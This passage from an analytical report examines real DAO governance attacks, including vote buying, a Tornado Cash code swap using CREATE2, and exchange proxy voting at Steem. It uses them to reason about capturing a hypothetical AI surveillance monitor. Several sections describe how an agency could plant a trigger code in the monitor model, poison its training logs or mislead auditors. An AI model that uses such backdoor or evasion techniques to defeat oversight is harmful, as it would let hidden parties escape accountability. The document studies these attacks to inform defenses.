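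Rekt and BTC-ECHO report a turnout of 2.9%, but neither gives the base. It can't be the total supply, since the votes cast were 1.004% of that, or the number of members, since seven voters out of more than 18,000 is 0.04%. A turnout of 2.9% would imply a base of about 30 trillion BONK, roughly a third of the supply, but it is unclear what that would represent. Without a known base, the figure can't be reliably compared with turnout in other DAOs. BTC-ECHO also says the treasury held 15 to 16% of all BONK, but 4.43 trillion is about 5%.

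About $190,000 worth of the stolen tokens went to an exchange, and the rest moved into a three-key multisig that Chainalysis named "BONK 2.0". One key belonged to the wallet that had cast the votes. According to *BonkDAO Says $20mn of BONK Drained in Governance Attack*, a proposal titled "A New Chapter" later appeared in the multisig. BonkDAO said it had notified law enforcement and was working with exchanges. A few days after the theft, Rekt reported that nobody had frozen any of the funds and nobody faced charges.

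Ogle, a pseudonymous adviser to another crypto project, raised the same argument as at Compound, asking "isn't this just a functioning DAO?" Taylor Monahan, a security expert, said that the term "governance attack" was loosely defined and that whether this one amounted to wire fraud was a separate question. But the case that the buyer was a legitimate investor is much weaker here than at Compound, because the Golden Boys proposed an investment, however self-interested, while the BonkDAO buyer sent himself the treasury.

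BonkDAO's members had six days to respond, which should have been enough. Earlier in 2026 an attacker tried to take over a dormant fund on Reserve, a protocol for baskets of tokens, by proposing to replace two of the fund's contracts. The developers received an alert as soon as the proposal appeared and warned the community on Telegram. Holders outvoted the attacker within 24 hours. This account comes from Hypernative, which sells the alerts and so has an interest in publicizing the case, and the fund held only about $80,000. Still, the case is fair evidence that a voting period protects a DAO only if someone is reading the proposals.

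### What an attack has to earn

An attacker who buys votes can sell the tokens again, so the purchase price overstates what he pays. An attack makes money if

$$E > (C - R) + F + B$$

where $E$ is what he can extract, $C$ is the purchase price of the votes, $R$ is what he gets when he resells them, $F$ is trading and transaction fees, and $B$ is the cost of borrowing any tokens or money he used.

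BONK lost about an eighth of its value and settled at around $4.40 per million tokens. The BonkDAO figures below assume that the attacker bought all the tokens he voted with and sold them at that price.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of votes ($C$) | 882 billion at $5.00 per million | $4.4 million |
| Resale of votes ($R$) | 882 billion at $4.40 per million | $3.9 million |
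| Net cost of votes | $C - R$ | $0.5 million |
| Treasury ($E$) | 4,426 billion at $4.40 per million | $19.5 million |
| Profit before fees and interest | | $19.0 million |

Lookonchain calculated a profit of $16.8 million by subtracting the full $4.4 million from the value of the treasury. That treats the votes as used up, although the attacker still owned them afterwards.

BTC-ECHO concluded that a DAO is open to attack if its treasury is worth more than five times the cost of a majority. The condition above gives a far lower threshold. With the table's 12% price fall and before fees, attacking BonkDAO would have been profitable even if its treasury had been worth only about a seventh of the attacker's purchase.

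If only votes in favour count towards the quorum, an attacker must reach the quorum and also exceed the votes against, so the larger of these two numbers determines how many votes he needs. At BonkDAO the quorum was more than a thousand times the number of votes against. The opposition mattered more at Compound, where about 633,000 votes were cast against the proposal and the quorum was 400,000.

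Where hardly anyone votes, the quorum determines how much an attacker must spend on tokens to control a DAO, so raising it is the obvious remedy. With a quorum of 4%, BonkDAO's attacker would have needed about 3.5 trillion BONK, or $17.6 million at the same price. If the token's price had then fallen 12%, he would have lost $2.1 million, still far less than the treasury was worth. But he would have had to find four times as much money, and buying that many tokens in a few days would have pushed the price up.

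A quorum above honest members' usual turnout also stops them from passing anything, and then only someone willing to buy the missing votes can pass a proposal.

### Term Labs: an electorate of one

A voting threshold set as a percentage protects a DAO only if the total it is measured against is large. In March 2026, tokens costing roughly $1,800 were enough to put $1.08 million at risk at Moonwell, another lending protocol, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). The attack on Term Finance five months later cost even less.

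Term Labs runs Term Finance, a market for loans at fixed interest rates. It also offered vaults, pooled funds that outside managers invested for depositors. Depositors could veto a manager's changes, but they had no votes until they "wrapped" their vault shares, or exchanged them for separate voting tokens, and almost nobody did. Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* found that five veto votes between August 2025 and June 2026 drew no voters. In the largest vault, which held ether, only one account could vote, and it had 0.05 voting tokens.

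On 17 August the attacker deposited half an ether in that vault, wrapped the shares and held 90.66% of the votes. Four days later he put $5 into each of five vaults that held the stablecoin USDC, where nobody else had any votes. He needed no votes to submit a proposal. Rekt's *Term Labs* lists the rules for passing one: half the votes in favour, a turnout of at least 5% and a voting period of just over six days. The first two rules counted only voting tokens, and he owned nearly all of those.

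One other person held 2,837 of the ether vault's roughly 2,838 shares but did not wrap them until 23 August, more than an hour after the money had gone. If this depositor had wrapped them before the attacker arrived, the attacker would have held less than 0.02% of the votes.

The first detailed account, *Term Finance* (Sawinyh, 2026), was written about four hours after the theft. It argued that the attacker had never needed a majority, because he held 0.017% of the vault's shares. That percentage is correct, but it counts the shares of all depositors, including those without votes. Nexus Mutual, Rekt and *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026) all describe a majority takeover, which fits the voting rules better.

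Sawinyh is persuasive about the rest. The managers' proposals took effect unless depositors objected, so depositors were used to doing nothing. The attacker copied the standard text of those proposals, which told depositors to vote yes to veto. But he attached his own instructions, so a depositor who followed the text would apparently have voted for the theft. The proposal was open for six days, and his payout address appeared in it six times.

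Term also had a seven-day delay after the vote, which should have given depositors a second chance to respond, but the proposal's first action set the delay to zero. The remaining actions then ran immediately, recalling the vault's money from its investments and sending 2,841.74 ether to the attacker. Twenty-two minutes later, the USDC vaults lost $1.68 million. The losses totaled about $8.5 million, which The Block calculated was 68% of everything in Term's vaults.

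This matters for the surveillance monitor, whose invented DAO has a two-day timelock. If the voters can change the timelock, a hostile majority can remove it and install a new model in one step. Sawinyh recommends that any change to a delay wait out the old delay first, or that voters have no power over the delay.

Estimates of what the attacker spent differ, but all are less than a thousandth of what he took. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) says $951 without showing the calculation. Nexus Mutual says less than $30, which leaves out the half ether described in its own account. At the price of ether on the day of the theft, all six deposits came to about $1,200.

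Term Labs shut down the affected vaults and wrote down the ether vault's shares by 97.1%. The attacker later sent 300 ether through Tornado Cash, according to Rekt. By early September the company had confirmed that the proposals cut the delay to zero, and said it had restored the vaults' fixed-rate loan positions. A full post-mortem had not yet been released, according to OneKey's *Term Labs Says Affected Vault Fixed-Rate Lending Positions Have Been Restored* (2026).

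### Does a falling price deter attackers?

Defenders of token voting often reply that an attacker has to own a large share of a project's tokens, so he loses money if he wrecks the project and the tokens fall in value.

It is possible to work out how large the punishment would have to be. Suppose the treasury consists of the DAO's own token, as the stolen part of BonkDAO's did. The attacker pays for $n$ tokens and ends up with those plus the $m$ tokens in the treasury. Leaving out fees, he makes money as long as the price falls by less than

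$$\frac{m}{m + n}$$

For BonkDAO, with 4,426 billion tokens in the treasury and 882 billion bought, this comes to 83%. BONK fell by about an eighth.

This weakens the more reassuring of Feichtinger and colleagues' comparisons, which left each DAO's own token out of its treasury. That method would have valued the 4.43 trillion BONK at zero, yet the tokens kept most of their price. But the attacker has sold few of them, and selling 5% of all BONK at once would drive the price down much further, so the $19 million is a value on paper.

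Attackers can also avoid the loss by borrowing their tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues mention another way, which is to buy derivatives that pay out when a token's price falls, but these exist only for some tokens. At Term, the attacker had so little at stake that losing all of it would not have mattered.

The reply is strongest for Compound. The group bought about 564,000 COMP to move 499,000. If it had simply been stealing the 499,000, it would have lost money if the price had fallen by more than 47%, and it carried the risk of owning COMP for months before the vote. The purchase had to be that large because opponents turned out in large numbers, but the group still judged the risk worth taking.

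### A prize without a market price

So far $E$ has been an amount of money. An agency that blinds the surveillance monitor might instead gain years of searches that no judge will question. Those have no market price, so the DAO's members can't look up their value to the agency as they could look up the value of a treasury.

A DAO that guards money can make itself a less attractive target by limiting how much of the treasury one proposal can spend, as Feichtinger and colleagues suggest. This keeps $E$ below the cost of the votes. The monitor has no obvious equivalent, because a single update that makes it ignore one agency's searches gives that agency everything it wanted.

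The deterrent of a falling price also depends on people noticing the attack. BonkDAO's holders knew within hours that their treasury was gone, and many of them sold. A corrupted model would keep producing reports, so nobody would have a reason to sell, and the agency could sell its tokens for close to what it paid. $R$ would then be almost as large as $C$. The agency would still need about $20 million to capture the invented DAO, but it would recover most of that money.

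Even private buyers could raise that sum. At the price implied by the Compound proposal, the 564,000 COMP that the group acquired was worth about $27 million. Making the votes more expensive would exclude such buyers. If each of the monitor's tokens cost $50 instead of $1, outvoting all 20 million delegated tokens would cost $1 billion. A government could still afford that, since the United States spends tens of billions of dollars a year on intelligence.

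A high token price would create another problem, because people would then hold the tokens as an investment. The price reflects what the tokens are worth to their owners, who may not be the people the monitor protects. Many owners would sell to an agency that offered twice the market price, even if they wished no one harm.

In 2023, the defenders of Indexed Finance proposed locking the funds away forever, which would have cut $E$ to zero, and the second attacker settled. The DAO later transferred control of its timelock to a multisig held by former contributors.

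The threat worked because the attacker wanted the money to survive. The equivalent for the monitor would be a rule that permanently shuts the system down when a hostile majority appears. A shutdown is better than a captured monitor, but an agency that wants to search without a warrant would be content with no monitor at all, and it could get that just by buying enough tokens to trigger the rule.

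## Tornado Cash, 2023: approved code that was later replaced

The buyers at Compound and BonkDAO needed to hold a majority of the votes themselves, because members who read their proposals had good reason to vote no. An attacker who can get honest members to vote yes needs far fewer tokens. On 20 May 2023, an attacker took over the DAO of Tornado Cash, the mixing service the Beanstalk attacker had used to hide his proceeds. Members approved one program, and the attacker replaced it with another before the DAO ran it.

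### How the code changed after the vote

Members of this DAO vote by locking its token, TORN, in a governance contract. Each proposal is a smart contract, and members approve its address. If the vote passes, whatever code is at that address runs with the governance contract's full powers. Proposers are supposed to publish the source code so that members can read it before voting, as 0xvj explains in *tornado cash goveranance takeover* (2023).

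The attacker presented his proposal as a penalty for cheating relayers, the operators who submit users' withdrawals for a fee. He wrote that it used the same logic as proposal 16, which members had already accepted. The code closely resembled the earlier proposal, but he added a function called `emergencyStop`, which made the contract erase itself. The name sounds like a safety feature, and 0xvj thinks the attacker chose it to hide his purpose.

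Erasing the contract would only have killed the proposal. The attacker also had to put new code at exactly the same address, which Ethereum normally prevents. It calculates the address of a new contract in one of two ways:

$$\text{CREATE: address} = \text{hash}(\text{creator}, \text{nonce})$$

$$\text{CREATE2: address} = \text{hash}(\text{0xFF}, \text{creator}, \text{salt}, \text{code})$$

The nonce is a counter that rises each time the creator makes another contract, so CREATE gives a new address every time. The salt is a value that the creator picks. With CREATE2 a creator can return to an old address by reusing the salt, but only with the same code, because different code gives a different address. Neither method allows a swap by itself, so the attacker combined them:

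1. He used CREATE2 to make an intermediate contract, the deployer.
2. The deployer used CREATE to make the proposal contract, with the code that members would read.
3. After the vote passed, he erased the proposal contract through `emergencyStop`. He then erased the deployer too, which wiped its counter.
4. He made the deployer again with CREATE2. Its code and salt were unchanged, so it returned to its old address with its counter back at the start.
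5. The deployer used CREATE again. Creator and counter were the same as the first time, so the new contract received the approved address, although its code was different.
6. The governance contract ran the new code.

Yajin Zhou of the security firm BlockSec, quoted in Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance*, explained why the attacker used a deployer. Creating the proposal contract directly with CREATE2 would have raised suspicion because the contract also had a self-destruct function. With the deployer, a reviewer had to notice that function and also check how the contract had been created.

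Ethereum's Dencun upgrade blocked this method in March 2024 by stopping contracts from erasing their code except in the transaction that creates them. Before that, *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) looked for the same weakness in the governance contracts themselves and identified one DAO whose developer could have replaced the code that counted its votes.

### Votes without tokens

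In the week before the attack, someone created a series of new addresses and locked zero TORN from each. People who noticed took this for a failed exploit. The replacement code then credited each address with 10,000 locked TORN, which gave the attacker 1.2 million votes. These figures imply about 120 addresses.

Security researcher samczsun counted about 700,000 genuine votes among the members, as Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reported, so the attacker held about 63% of the total. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, gives only 70,000 genuine votes, but that figure is probably missing a zero, since Rekt also gives 700,000.

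The price of a majority hardly mattered here, unlike at Compound, because the attacker wrote most of his votes directly into the contract's records. He had bought some TORN on exchanges beforehand, but no deposits backed the balances he wrote in, so the tokens he then withdrew were ones that other members had locked.

The attacker took 483,000 TORN, which Behnke values at about $2.17 million, or $4.50 each. That is a fair measure of what the members lost, but the attacker made much less because selling so many tokens at once pushed down the price. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023), he swapped all but 39,000 for 485 ether, worth $890,000, or about $2 per token. Fortune's *Hacker drained 1 million dollars from Tornado Cash governance system* (2023) cites a slightly higher estimate from the security firm CertiK, which counted 572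 ether that he sent through Tornado Cash itself.

He couldn't touch the roughly $275 million that users had deposited in the mixing pools, because the DAO had no power over those contracts. He could have changed the router, the program that passes deposits and withdrawals to the pools, to redirect or block new transactions. The possible damage depended on how much the members themselves had the power to change. The designers of the surveillance monitor could likewise limit the damage by keeping the original access logs in an archive that no vote can alter, though the model itself would still have to be replaceable. If somebody captured the model, a court could later run an uncompromised version on the same logs and find the searches that the captured one had let through.

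On 21 May, the day after the takeover, the attacker proposed to set his fake votes back to zero. A community member known as Tornadosaurus-Hex, who had read the proposal, said the members had no choice. The proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against.

Nobody has established why the attacker gave control back. OpenZeppelin (2023) suggests that he cared more about selling the tokens than about holding the DAO hostage, which fits the order of events, since he had already sold most of what he took. Rekt raised the possibility that he wanted to lift the price of the tokens he still had. TORN did rise 10% on the news, but that added only about $16,000 to the value of his remaining 39,000 tokens. Whatever his reason, the members got their DAO back because he no longer wanted control of it, whereas an agency that captured the monitor would want to keep control.

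### The gap between description and execution

The members had read a description saying that the code matched proposal 16. The code they could inspect differed from proposal 16 by one function, and the code that the DAO ran differed from both. The governance contract did not check any of these against the others. Feichtinger and colleagues consider this a general vulnerability, because DAOs cannot guarantee that a proposal's description matches its code.

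A DAO can prevent approved code from being swapped by checking the code's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from it. Changing even one character gives a different hash. If Tornado Cash's governance contract had stored the hash of the proposal's code when voting opened, and refused to run code with a different hash, the replacement would have failed. On Solana, a new version of a program waits in a holding account until the vote is over. *How to Hack a DAO*, by Neodyme, a security firm that audits Solana programs, advises voters to check that the proposer has given up control of that account, since the proposer could otherwise change the code after they approve it.

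A hash does not protect voters from a false description of the code. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 10,000 executed proposals on Ethereum and found 69 previously unreported ones that showed clear malicious intent. The projects have confirmed nine. In one, at a project called Pepe Cash, the attacker copied the wording of an earlier approved proposal. According to the text, about 4 trillion tokens would go to a marketing wallet, but the code sent about 12.6 trillion to an address that the proposer controlled.

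Cai and colleagues also reviewed 33 documented attacks on DAOs since 2016 and judged that a mismatch between description and execution was central to 26 of them, with losses of about $201 million. The count depends heavily on the definition, since Feichtinger and colleagues classed only 9 of their 28 incidents as exploiting interfaces or human behaviour, the category that includes disguised proposals. If the $201 million includes Beanstalk's $182 million, most of it comes from one case, in which the attacker won by using borrowed votes rather than by deceiving voters.

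Few members can check the code, and the tools they rely on may not help. Tally's site can show a preview of what a proposal will do, but Cai and colleagues note that the proposer supplies it. *Be Careful What You Vote For* (DSHR's Blog, 2023) compares this with Californian ballot propositions, where voters also know the legal text mostly from a summary, but a neutral analyst writes it. For over three months in 2021, a bug on Tally also recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour, although Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that this significantly influenced a result.

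Cai and colleagues built a program that checks whether a proposal's code does what its description says. It copies the state of the blockchain just after somebody submits a proposal, simulates the vote and the execution, and lists every action the code takes. A language model then looks for a passage in the description that supports each action, and the program flags any action without one. In tests, the program caught 98.3% of mismatches, and 81.7% of its warnings were correct. When the researchers simply asked a language model whether the description and execution agreed, the model caught 46.6% of mismatches.

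This would be a real improvement for most DAOs, but it would probably not have stopped the Tornado Cash attack. The program simulates the code as submitted, which never called `emergencyStop` when it ran. At that point the harmful code did not exist, which is why a DAO needs the hash as well as the simulation.

Even both together are not enough, because members can approve code with nothing hidden in it and still get a result they never approved. Neodyme gives an example with 1,000 tokens, split equally among three members and the treasury. One member proposes to give each of the four another 1,000, which would leave their shares unchanged. The proposal passes as four separate transactions, and the proposer executes only the one that pays him, which gives him 1,250 of 2,000 tokens. With 62.5% of the votes, he passes a second proposal that creates 20,000 more for himself before executing the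 other three transactions.

Neodyme found that some approved proposals stayed executable long after the vote, and recommends a deadline for executing them. Approvals of monitor versions would also need to expire. Suppose an agency has learned to fool version 3 of the monitor, and the DAO replaces it with version 4. If the approval of version 3 never expires, an operator could load version 3 again and point to a valid vote and a matching hash.

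### Proposals that nobody read, and one that somebody did

Synthetify, a financial protocol on Solana, shows that an attacker needs little disguise when members have stopped paying attention. Its DAO had been inactive since December 2022. An attacker bought enough of its token to submit proposals and outvote the three largest holders combined. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attacker then submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months. Each was open for seven days, and nobody else voted on them.

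After establishing that nobody was watching, the attacker submitted a proposal that looked like more spam but contained code to withdraw the DAO's funds. It passed without opposition on 17 October 2023. Binance's *Synthetify Suffers $230,000 Loss Due to Governance Failure* (2023) gives a smaller count of ten proposals that looked identical, nine of them empty. The larger count may include earlier tests. The attacker took about $230,000 and left about $90,000. Members noticed only after he had sent the money to Tornado Cash.

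The decoys gave the attacker information at almost no risk, because an empty proposal harms nobody and is easy to explain away. But they also gave the members two months of warning. A DAO could treat any proposal that passes on one holder's votes as an alarm and suspend execution until more members respond. An agency could test the monitor's DAO in the same way by submitting trivial updates, such as a corrected date format, until the reviewers stopped opening the files.

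In 2026, a Tornado Cash proposal drew closer scrutiny. Its stated purpose was to set up a new fee structure and a "brand-new dynamic deflationary economic model". Researchers at L2BEAT, a group that assesses the risks of Ethereum-based networks, flagged it because it pointed to a contract with unpublished source code. Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces 'malicious' governance attack, researchers warn* reports that the researchers considered this very unusual for the DAO and a clear sign of malice. The proposal still reached members, which suggests that the DAO's rule about published code is a custom that its governance contract does not enforce.

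Pascal Caversaccio, a researcher at the Security Alliance, analysed the proposal and said that its real purpose was to replace important addresses with lookalikes. One was the address of the governance contract, which held $23 million worth of TORN. The attacker's version matched the first 15 of its 42 characters. Ethereum addresses always begin with "0x", so the attacker had to match the other 13 by trial. Each has 16 possible values, so this needed about $16^{13}$ attempts, or 4.5 quadrillion. That is feasible with enough graphics processors, and worth the cost if members compare only the beginning of an address, as many people do.

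Caversaccio urged holders to vote the proposal down. Protos published its report on the day of the warning and does not give the result of the vote, so the case is good evidence that outside experts can detect such a proposal early, but not that members acted on the warning. The proposal was also detected partly because the attacker was careless. The 2023 proposal passed even though its code was public, because that code looked familiar.

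### Why an AI update is harder to check

A model's weights are a file, so a hash can identify them as exactly as it identifies a contract's code. If the invented DAO approved the hash of a new version, anyone with a copy of the file could check whether it was the approved one. (Proving that the operators' servers run that file is a separate problem.) Checking the hash would prevent the kind of swap that Tornado Cash suffered. It would not reveal harmful behaviour already in the approved file, which the monitor's voters would find much harder to detect than Tornado Cash's voters would in a contract.

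A careful reader could have found `emergencyStop` in the published code within minutes. A model's weights are billions of numbers, with no readable line such as "ignore this agency's searches" to find. Simulation is also less useful for checking a model than for checking a proposal. A proposal's code usually performs a short list of actions once, so a checker can compare each one with the description. A new model will judge every search in every future log, so testers can only try a sample.

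The agency could exploit this by arranging for the new version to allow any search whose case number ends in a particular eight-character code. With 36 letters and digits, there are about 2.8 trillion possible codes. If the testers replayed a million old searches with random endings, they would have about a one in 2.8 million chance of hitting the right one. The model would pass the tests and its hash would match, and the agency could then type the code whenever it wanted to search without a warrant.

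Researchers have planted triggers of this kind in real models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues added 250 doctored documents to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Models of every size then produced gibberish when given a trigger phrase, although the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Producing gibberish is much simpler than selectively approving searches, so the number may not apply there. But the result matters for the monitor because the agencies supply its logs. If developers train new versions on those logs, an agency could try to plant a trigger without access to the training process.

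Audits can find hidden behaviour under good conditions. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams, who did not know the aim, to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data worked it out. The fourth team failed, and it could only send the model questions and read its replies.

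That is more encouraging than the arithmetic about case numbers, since the successful teams could search the data and study the model's internal activity and did not have to guess a trigger. But they examined a single model and knew that they were looking for something. Synthetify's members were not looking, and an audit of every update would be expensive. The Tornado Cash proposals were short programs, yet Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of CertiK, told Fortune after the attack that auditing each proposal was necessary but slow and costly, and that the industry did not do it.

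Voters would also need to know what an update is for, but telling them creates a risk. DSHR's Blog points out that a DAO can't fix a flaw by vote without disclosing it, and that anyone can exploit the flaw until the fix takes effect. At Compound, that wait was once about ten days. In the invented DAO, the delay, the vote and the timelock add up to nine days. If the description of version 4 explained which searches version 3 had missed, every agency would have nine days to make more of them.

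The auditing experiment suggests that the DAO should give reviewers the training data along with the weights. For a monitor trained on police logs, this data would include the phone records and camera searches of real people, so the DAO could not publish it to thousands of anonymous token holders. It would have to choose a small group of auditors with security clearance. The token holders would then have to rely on the auditors' judgment when they voted, and an agency that wanted a dishonest version approved would only have to deceive or corrupt the auditors.

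## Steem, 2020: votes cast by people who did not own the tokens

On 2 March 2020, three exchanges voted with their customers' deposits on Steem, a blockchain for social media. They helped Justin Sun, the entrepreneur who later borrowed MKR, replace the operators who ran the chain. The customers' tokens decided the outcome, but the customers did not vote, unlike the Tornado Cash token holders, whom the attacker deceived into voting for his proposal.

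### How Steem elected its operators

Steem's best-known application, Steemit, is a discussion site similar to Reddit that pays users in STEEM, the blockchain's token, for writing popular posts. A committee of 21 operators, called witnesses, ran the chain. They took turns adding a block every three seconds, and if 17 of them agreed, they could change the chain's rules or block accounts.

Token holders elected 20 of the witnesses, and the last seat rotated among the runners-up. To vote, holders had to lock up STEEM and could withdraw it only in thirteen weekly instalments. Each holder could support up to 30 candidates or appoint a proxy to choose them.

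Someone with a million locked tokens could put their full weight behind each of 20 candidates instead of dividing it among them, so one bloc could win every elected seat without a majority. If one bloc had 40% of the votes and two others had 30% each, and each backed a different set of 20 candidates, the largest bloc would elect all 20 witnesses.

### Forty-four minutes

Steemit Inc., which launched Steem, held about 20% of all STEEM as a founding stake and had promised not to vote with it. Brave New Coin's *Steemit takes control as exchanges reject a hostile takeover* quotes a user who called the promise a "social contract" that reserved the stake for developing the network. According to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, the company's chairman announced on 14 February 2020 that he had sold Steemit to Sun, the founder of the TRON blockchain. Sun had not promised to refrain from voting with the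 stake.

On 24 February the witnesses installed software that stopped five accounts, including Steemit's main one, from voting or transferring tokens. Sun needed 17 witnesses to lift the freeze, and he couldn't use the frozen tokens to elect them.

Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*, reconstructed from the blockchain's records how he got them on 2 March.

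| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| First 27 minutes | Three accounts locked up $7,469,573 worth of STEEM. They and six others appointed the same proxy. |
| Next 8 minutes | The proxy voted for 20 candidates who had previously had almost no support. All 20 won seats. |
| Last 9 minutes | The new witnesses lifted the freeze, and the founding stake began voting for them too. |

Most of the new votes came from the exchanges Huobi, Binance and Poloniex, which together locked up more than 42 million STEEM, according to The Block. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0*, traced the accounts behind the proxy and found that almost none had taken part in an election before. Steemit's main account had not voted since August 2016. Most Steem users knew that exchanges and Steemit held large amounts of STEEM, but regarded them as neutral and thought a takeover was possible only in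 theory.

The study also measured how widely power was spread by finding the smallest number of voters who together accounted for more than half of the blocks. That number fell from 49 to 2 around the day of the takeover.

The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reported that Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes within a day and denied that anyone had bribed them. Their withdrawal made little difference, because the founding stake could already vote again. Sun needed the exchanges only until his witnesses lifted the freeze, much as the Beanstalk attacker needed his loan only until the protocol ran his code. Poloniex kept voting for about two and a half months.

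In response, a well-known Steem user asked others either to make him their proxy or to use all 30 of their votes for the witnesses who had just lost their seats. Within a day, users made nearly 40,000 votes and delegations, about a hundred times the usual daily number. Ten days later, all the witnesses he had recommended were in the top 25. Sun's opponents had recovered much of their strength, but they needed 17 seats to freeze the founding stake again.

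Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, said the takeover was apparently the first big "de facto bribe attack" on token voting, the bribe being the convenience that exchanges offer customers in return for their votes (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2020). "Bribe" is a stretch, because a person who takes a bribe knows what he is selling, and most of these customers probably did not know that their deposits carried votes.

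### Two complaints about property

Sun said he had acted to protect "the sanctity of private property" from "malicious hackers", according to ForkLog. His complaint has some merit, because he had bought the tokens and a committee disabled them without a hearing, before he had voted with any of them. The freeze also had to cover transfers, because otherwise he could have moved the tokens to new accounts and voted from there. He therefore could not use a fifth of all STEEM in any way.

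Nothing in the blockchain's code enforced Steemit's promise about the stake, although the witnesses could argue that anyone buying the company should have known about it. The promise should have been written into the code before the sale, when Steemit could have agreed to the restriction.

The exchanges' customers had a better complaint than Sun did. They had deposited STEEM to trade or store it, and the exchanges used it in a dispute without asking them. The exchanges also locked the tokens up. They could cancel their votes in seconds but could recover the STEEM only over thirteen weeks, and in the meantime they would have had to use other reserves to pay any customer who wanted to withdraw. Even if the freeze was wrong, Sun had a claim only to his own tokens, which did not give him the right to use other people's.

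A similar dispute on another blockchain, EOSIO, ended differently. In December 2021 its founding company, Block.one, planned to transfer about 6% of all EOS tokens to another firm. EOSIO's operators blocked the company from controlling those tokens, and nobody took over the committee. Li and colleagues attribute this to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers, though Block.one also had a much smaller stake than Sun. In both cases the operators had the same power to freeze a stake, and whether they used it justly depended on who held the seats.

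### What leaving saved

On 20 March 2020, Sun's opponents started a new blockchain called Hive, which copied Steem's records up to that day but left out the founding stake. They did not need Sun's permission because the records and software were public. Most of the leading witnesses moved too. Of the top 27 on Hive, only two stopped producing blocks after the takeover.

Hive also ran somewhat more reliably. In the year after the split, it produced 136,544 more blocks than Steem, a difference of about 360 a day out of an expected 28,800.

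But the community could not take the original chain with it, and anyone who still owned STEEM depended on the new witnesses, who had been elected with Sun's stake. On 20 May those witnesses changed the software again and confiscated 23.6 million STEEM, worth about $6.3 million, from 64 accounts. Sun had himself objected when the earlier witnesses froze his tokens. The announcement of the confiscation, quoted by CoinDesk (2020), accused the accounts' owners of "criminal activities" that threatened the blockchain.

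The *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* offered the owners a kind of appeal, in which community members could propose that the witnesses exempt certain accounts. Somebody instead diverted the confiscated tokens to the exchange Bittrex, hoping it would return them to their owners. CoinDesk's *Caught Up in Steem Squabble, Bittrex to Return Tokens Diverted* quotes the exchange as saying that the blockchain's consensus, "regardless of how it was reached", had assigned the tokens to an account called community321. A vote with customers' deposits had helped produce that consensus, but Bittrex, an outside company, still treated it as authoritative.

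Moving to Hive did not restore the earlier distribution of voting power. Before the takeover, it took 49 voters to account for half of Steem's blocks. On the day of the split, it took 29 on Hive and five on Steem. The gap between the two chains was still large a year later.

Steem's users could move because they made up the network. Leaving would achieve less if someone captured the surveillance monitor, because its logs come from the police and intelligence agencies, not from the people it protects. If the monitor's weights were public, its defenders could run an uncompromised copy on their own servers, but the agencies could keep sending logs only to the captured version. The judge and the parliamentary committee would also have to decide which monitor's reports to believe.

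### Voting rules that might have stopped it

The simplest defence would have been a delay before votes took effect. Li and colleagues suggest this to give a community time to respond. Votes at Steem counted at once, so the new witnesses were in office minutes after the proxy voted. With a three-day delay, Binance and Huobi would have withdrawn their votes before they counted. That might well have been enough to prevent the takeover, since the founding stake would still have been frozen. A delay would not stop an exchange that was willing to anger its customers.

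Another defence is to limit how many candidates each holder can support. *How Hard is Takeover*, by Li and colleagues, calculates how much this would help. Suppose the defenders hold $D$ tokens and all vote together, and the attacker holds $A$. The attacker needs 17 of the 20 elected seats, so the defenders can stop the takeover by winning four.

With 30 votes each, the attacker can put all $A$ tokens behind each of 17 candidates, and he wins if $A > D$. With four votes each, the defenders lose nothing, because they can still put all $D$ tokens behind each of four candidates. The attacker's tokens now give him only $4A$ votes to spread over 17 candidates, so he wins only if

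$$\frac{4A}{17} > D, \quad \text{that is,} \quad A > 4.25D$$

The attacker would therefore need more than four times as many tokens as the defenders. This result assumes disciplined defenders, but more than half of Steem's voters consistently supported fewer than three candidates, although each could support up to 30. When Li and colleagues simulated elections with voters' actual choices, a limit of one vote each still gave Steem the most protection.

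The same arithmetic lets a minority block any change. If each voter has four votes, anyone who controls a little over 19% of the votes cast can hold four seats, which is enough to do so. If the surveillance monitor's DAO elected a committee in this way, an agency that had learned to fool the current version could block every replacement and would not need to install a dishonest version. This would take about four million of the invented DAO's 20 million delegated tokens, at a cost of about $4 million.

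### Custodians and lenders

When customers leave tokens on an exchange, the blockchain records the exchange as the owner. A DAO's contract therefore counts any vote the exchange casts with those tokens, even though they belong to thousands of other people.

An exchange can gain voting power over its customers' tokens without planning to. In October 2022, Binance appeared among the largest delegates at Uniswap, with about 13 million UNI. Changpeng Zhao, then its chief executive, said that a transfer between Binance's own wallets had delegated the tokens automatically, and that Binance does not vote with customers' tokens. The explanation is plausible, because UNI that arrives at an address with an active delegation counts for that delegate at once. The amount was well short of the 40 million votes in favour that a Uniswap proposal needed, but only Binance's own policy prevented it from voting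 with those tokens.

If one exchange held 25 million of the invented DAO's idle tokens, it could delegate them to itself and outvote everyone who had already delegated. The earlier estimate that a majority costs about $20 million assumes that an agency has to buy the tokens. A government that licenses the exchange could pressure it to vote without paying anything. The snapshot and the delay before voting would not stop this, because the exchange already holds the tokens and can keep them as long as it needs.

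Lending protocols also separate votes from ownership. Someone who deposits COMP to earn interest no longer controls the votes, and whoever borrows the tokens can cast them. Sun's reported borrowing of MKR and COMP relied on this, as did part of the Golden Boys' winning vote at Compound. Depositors earn a little interest but bear the whole risk that a borrower's vote will damage the project.

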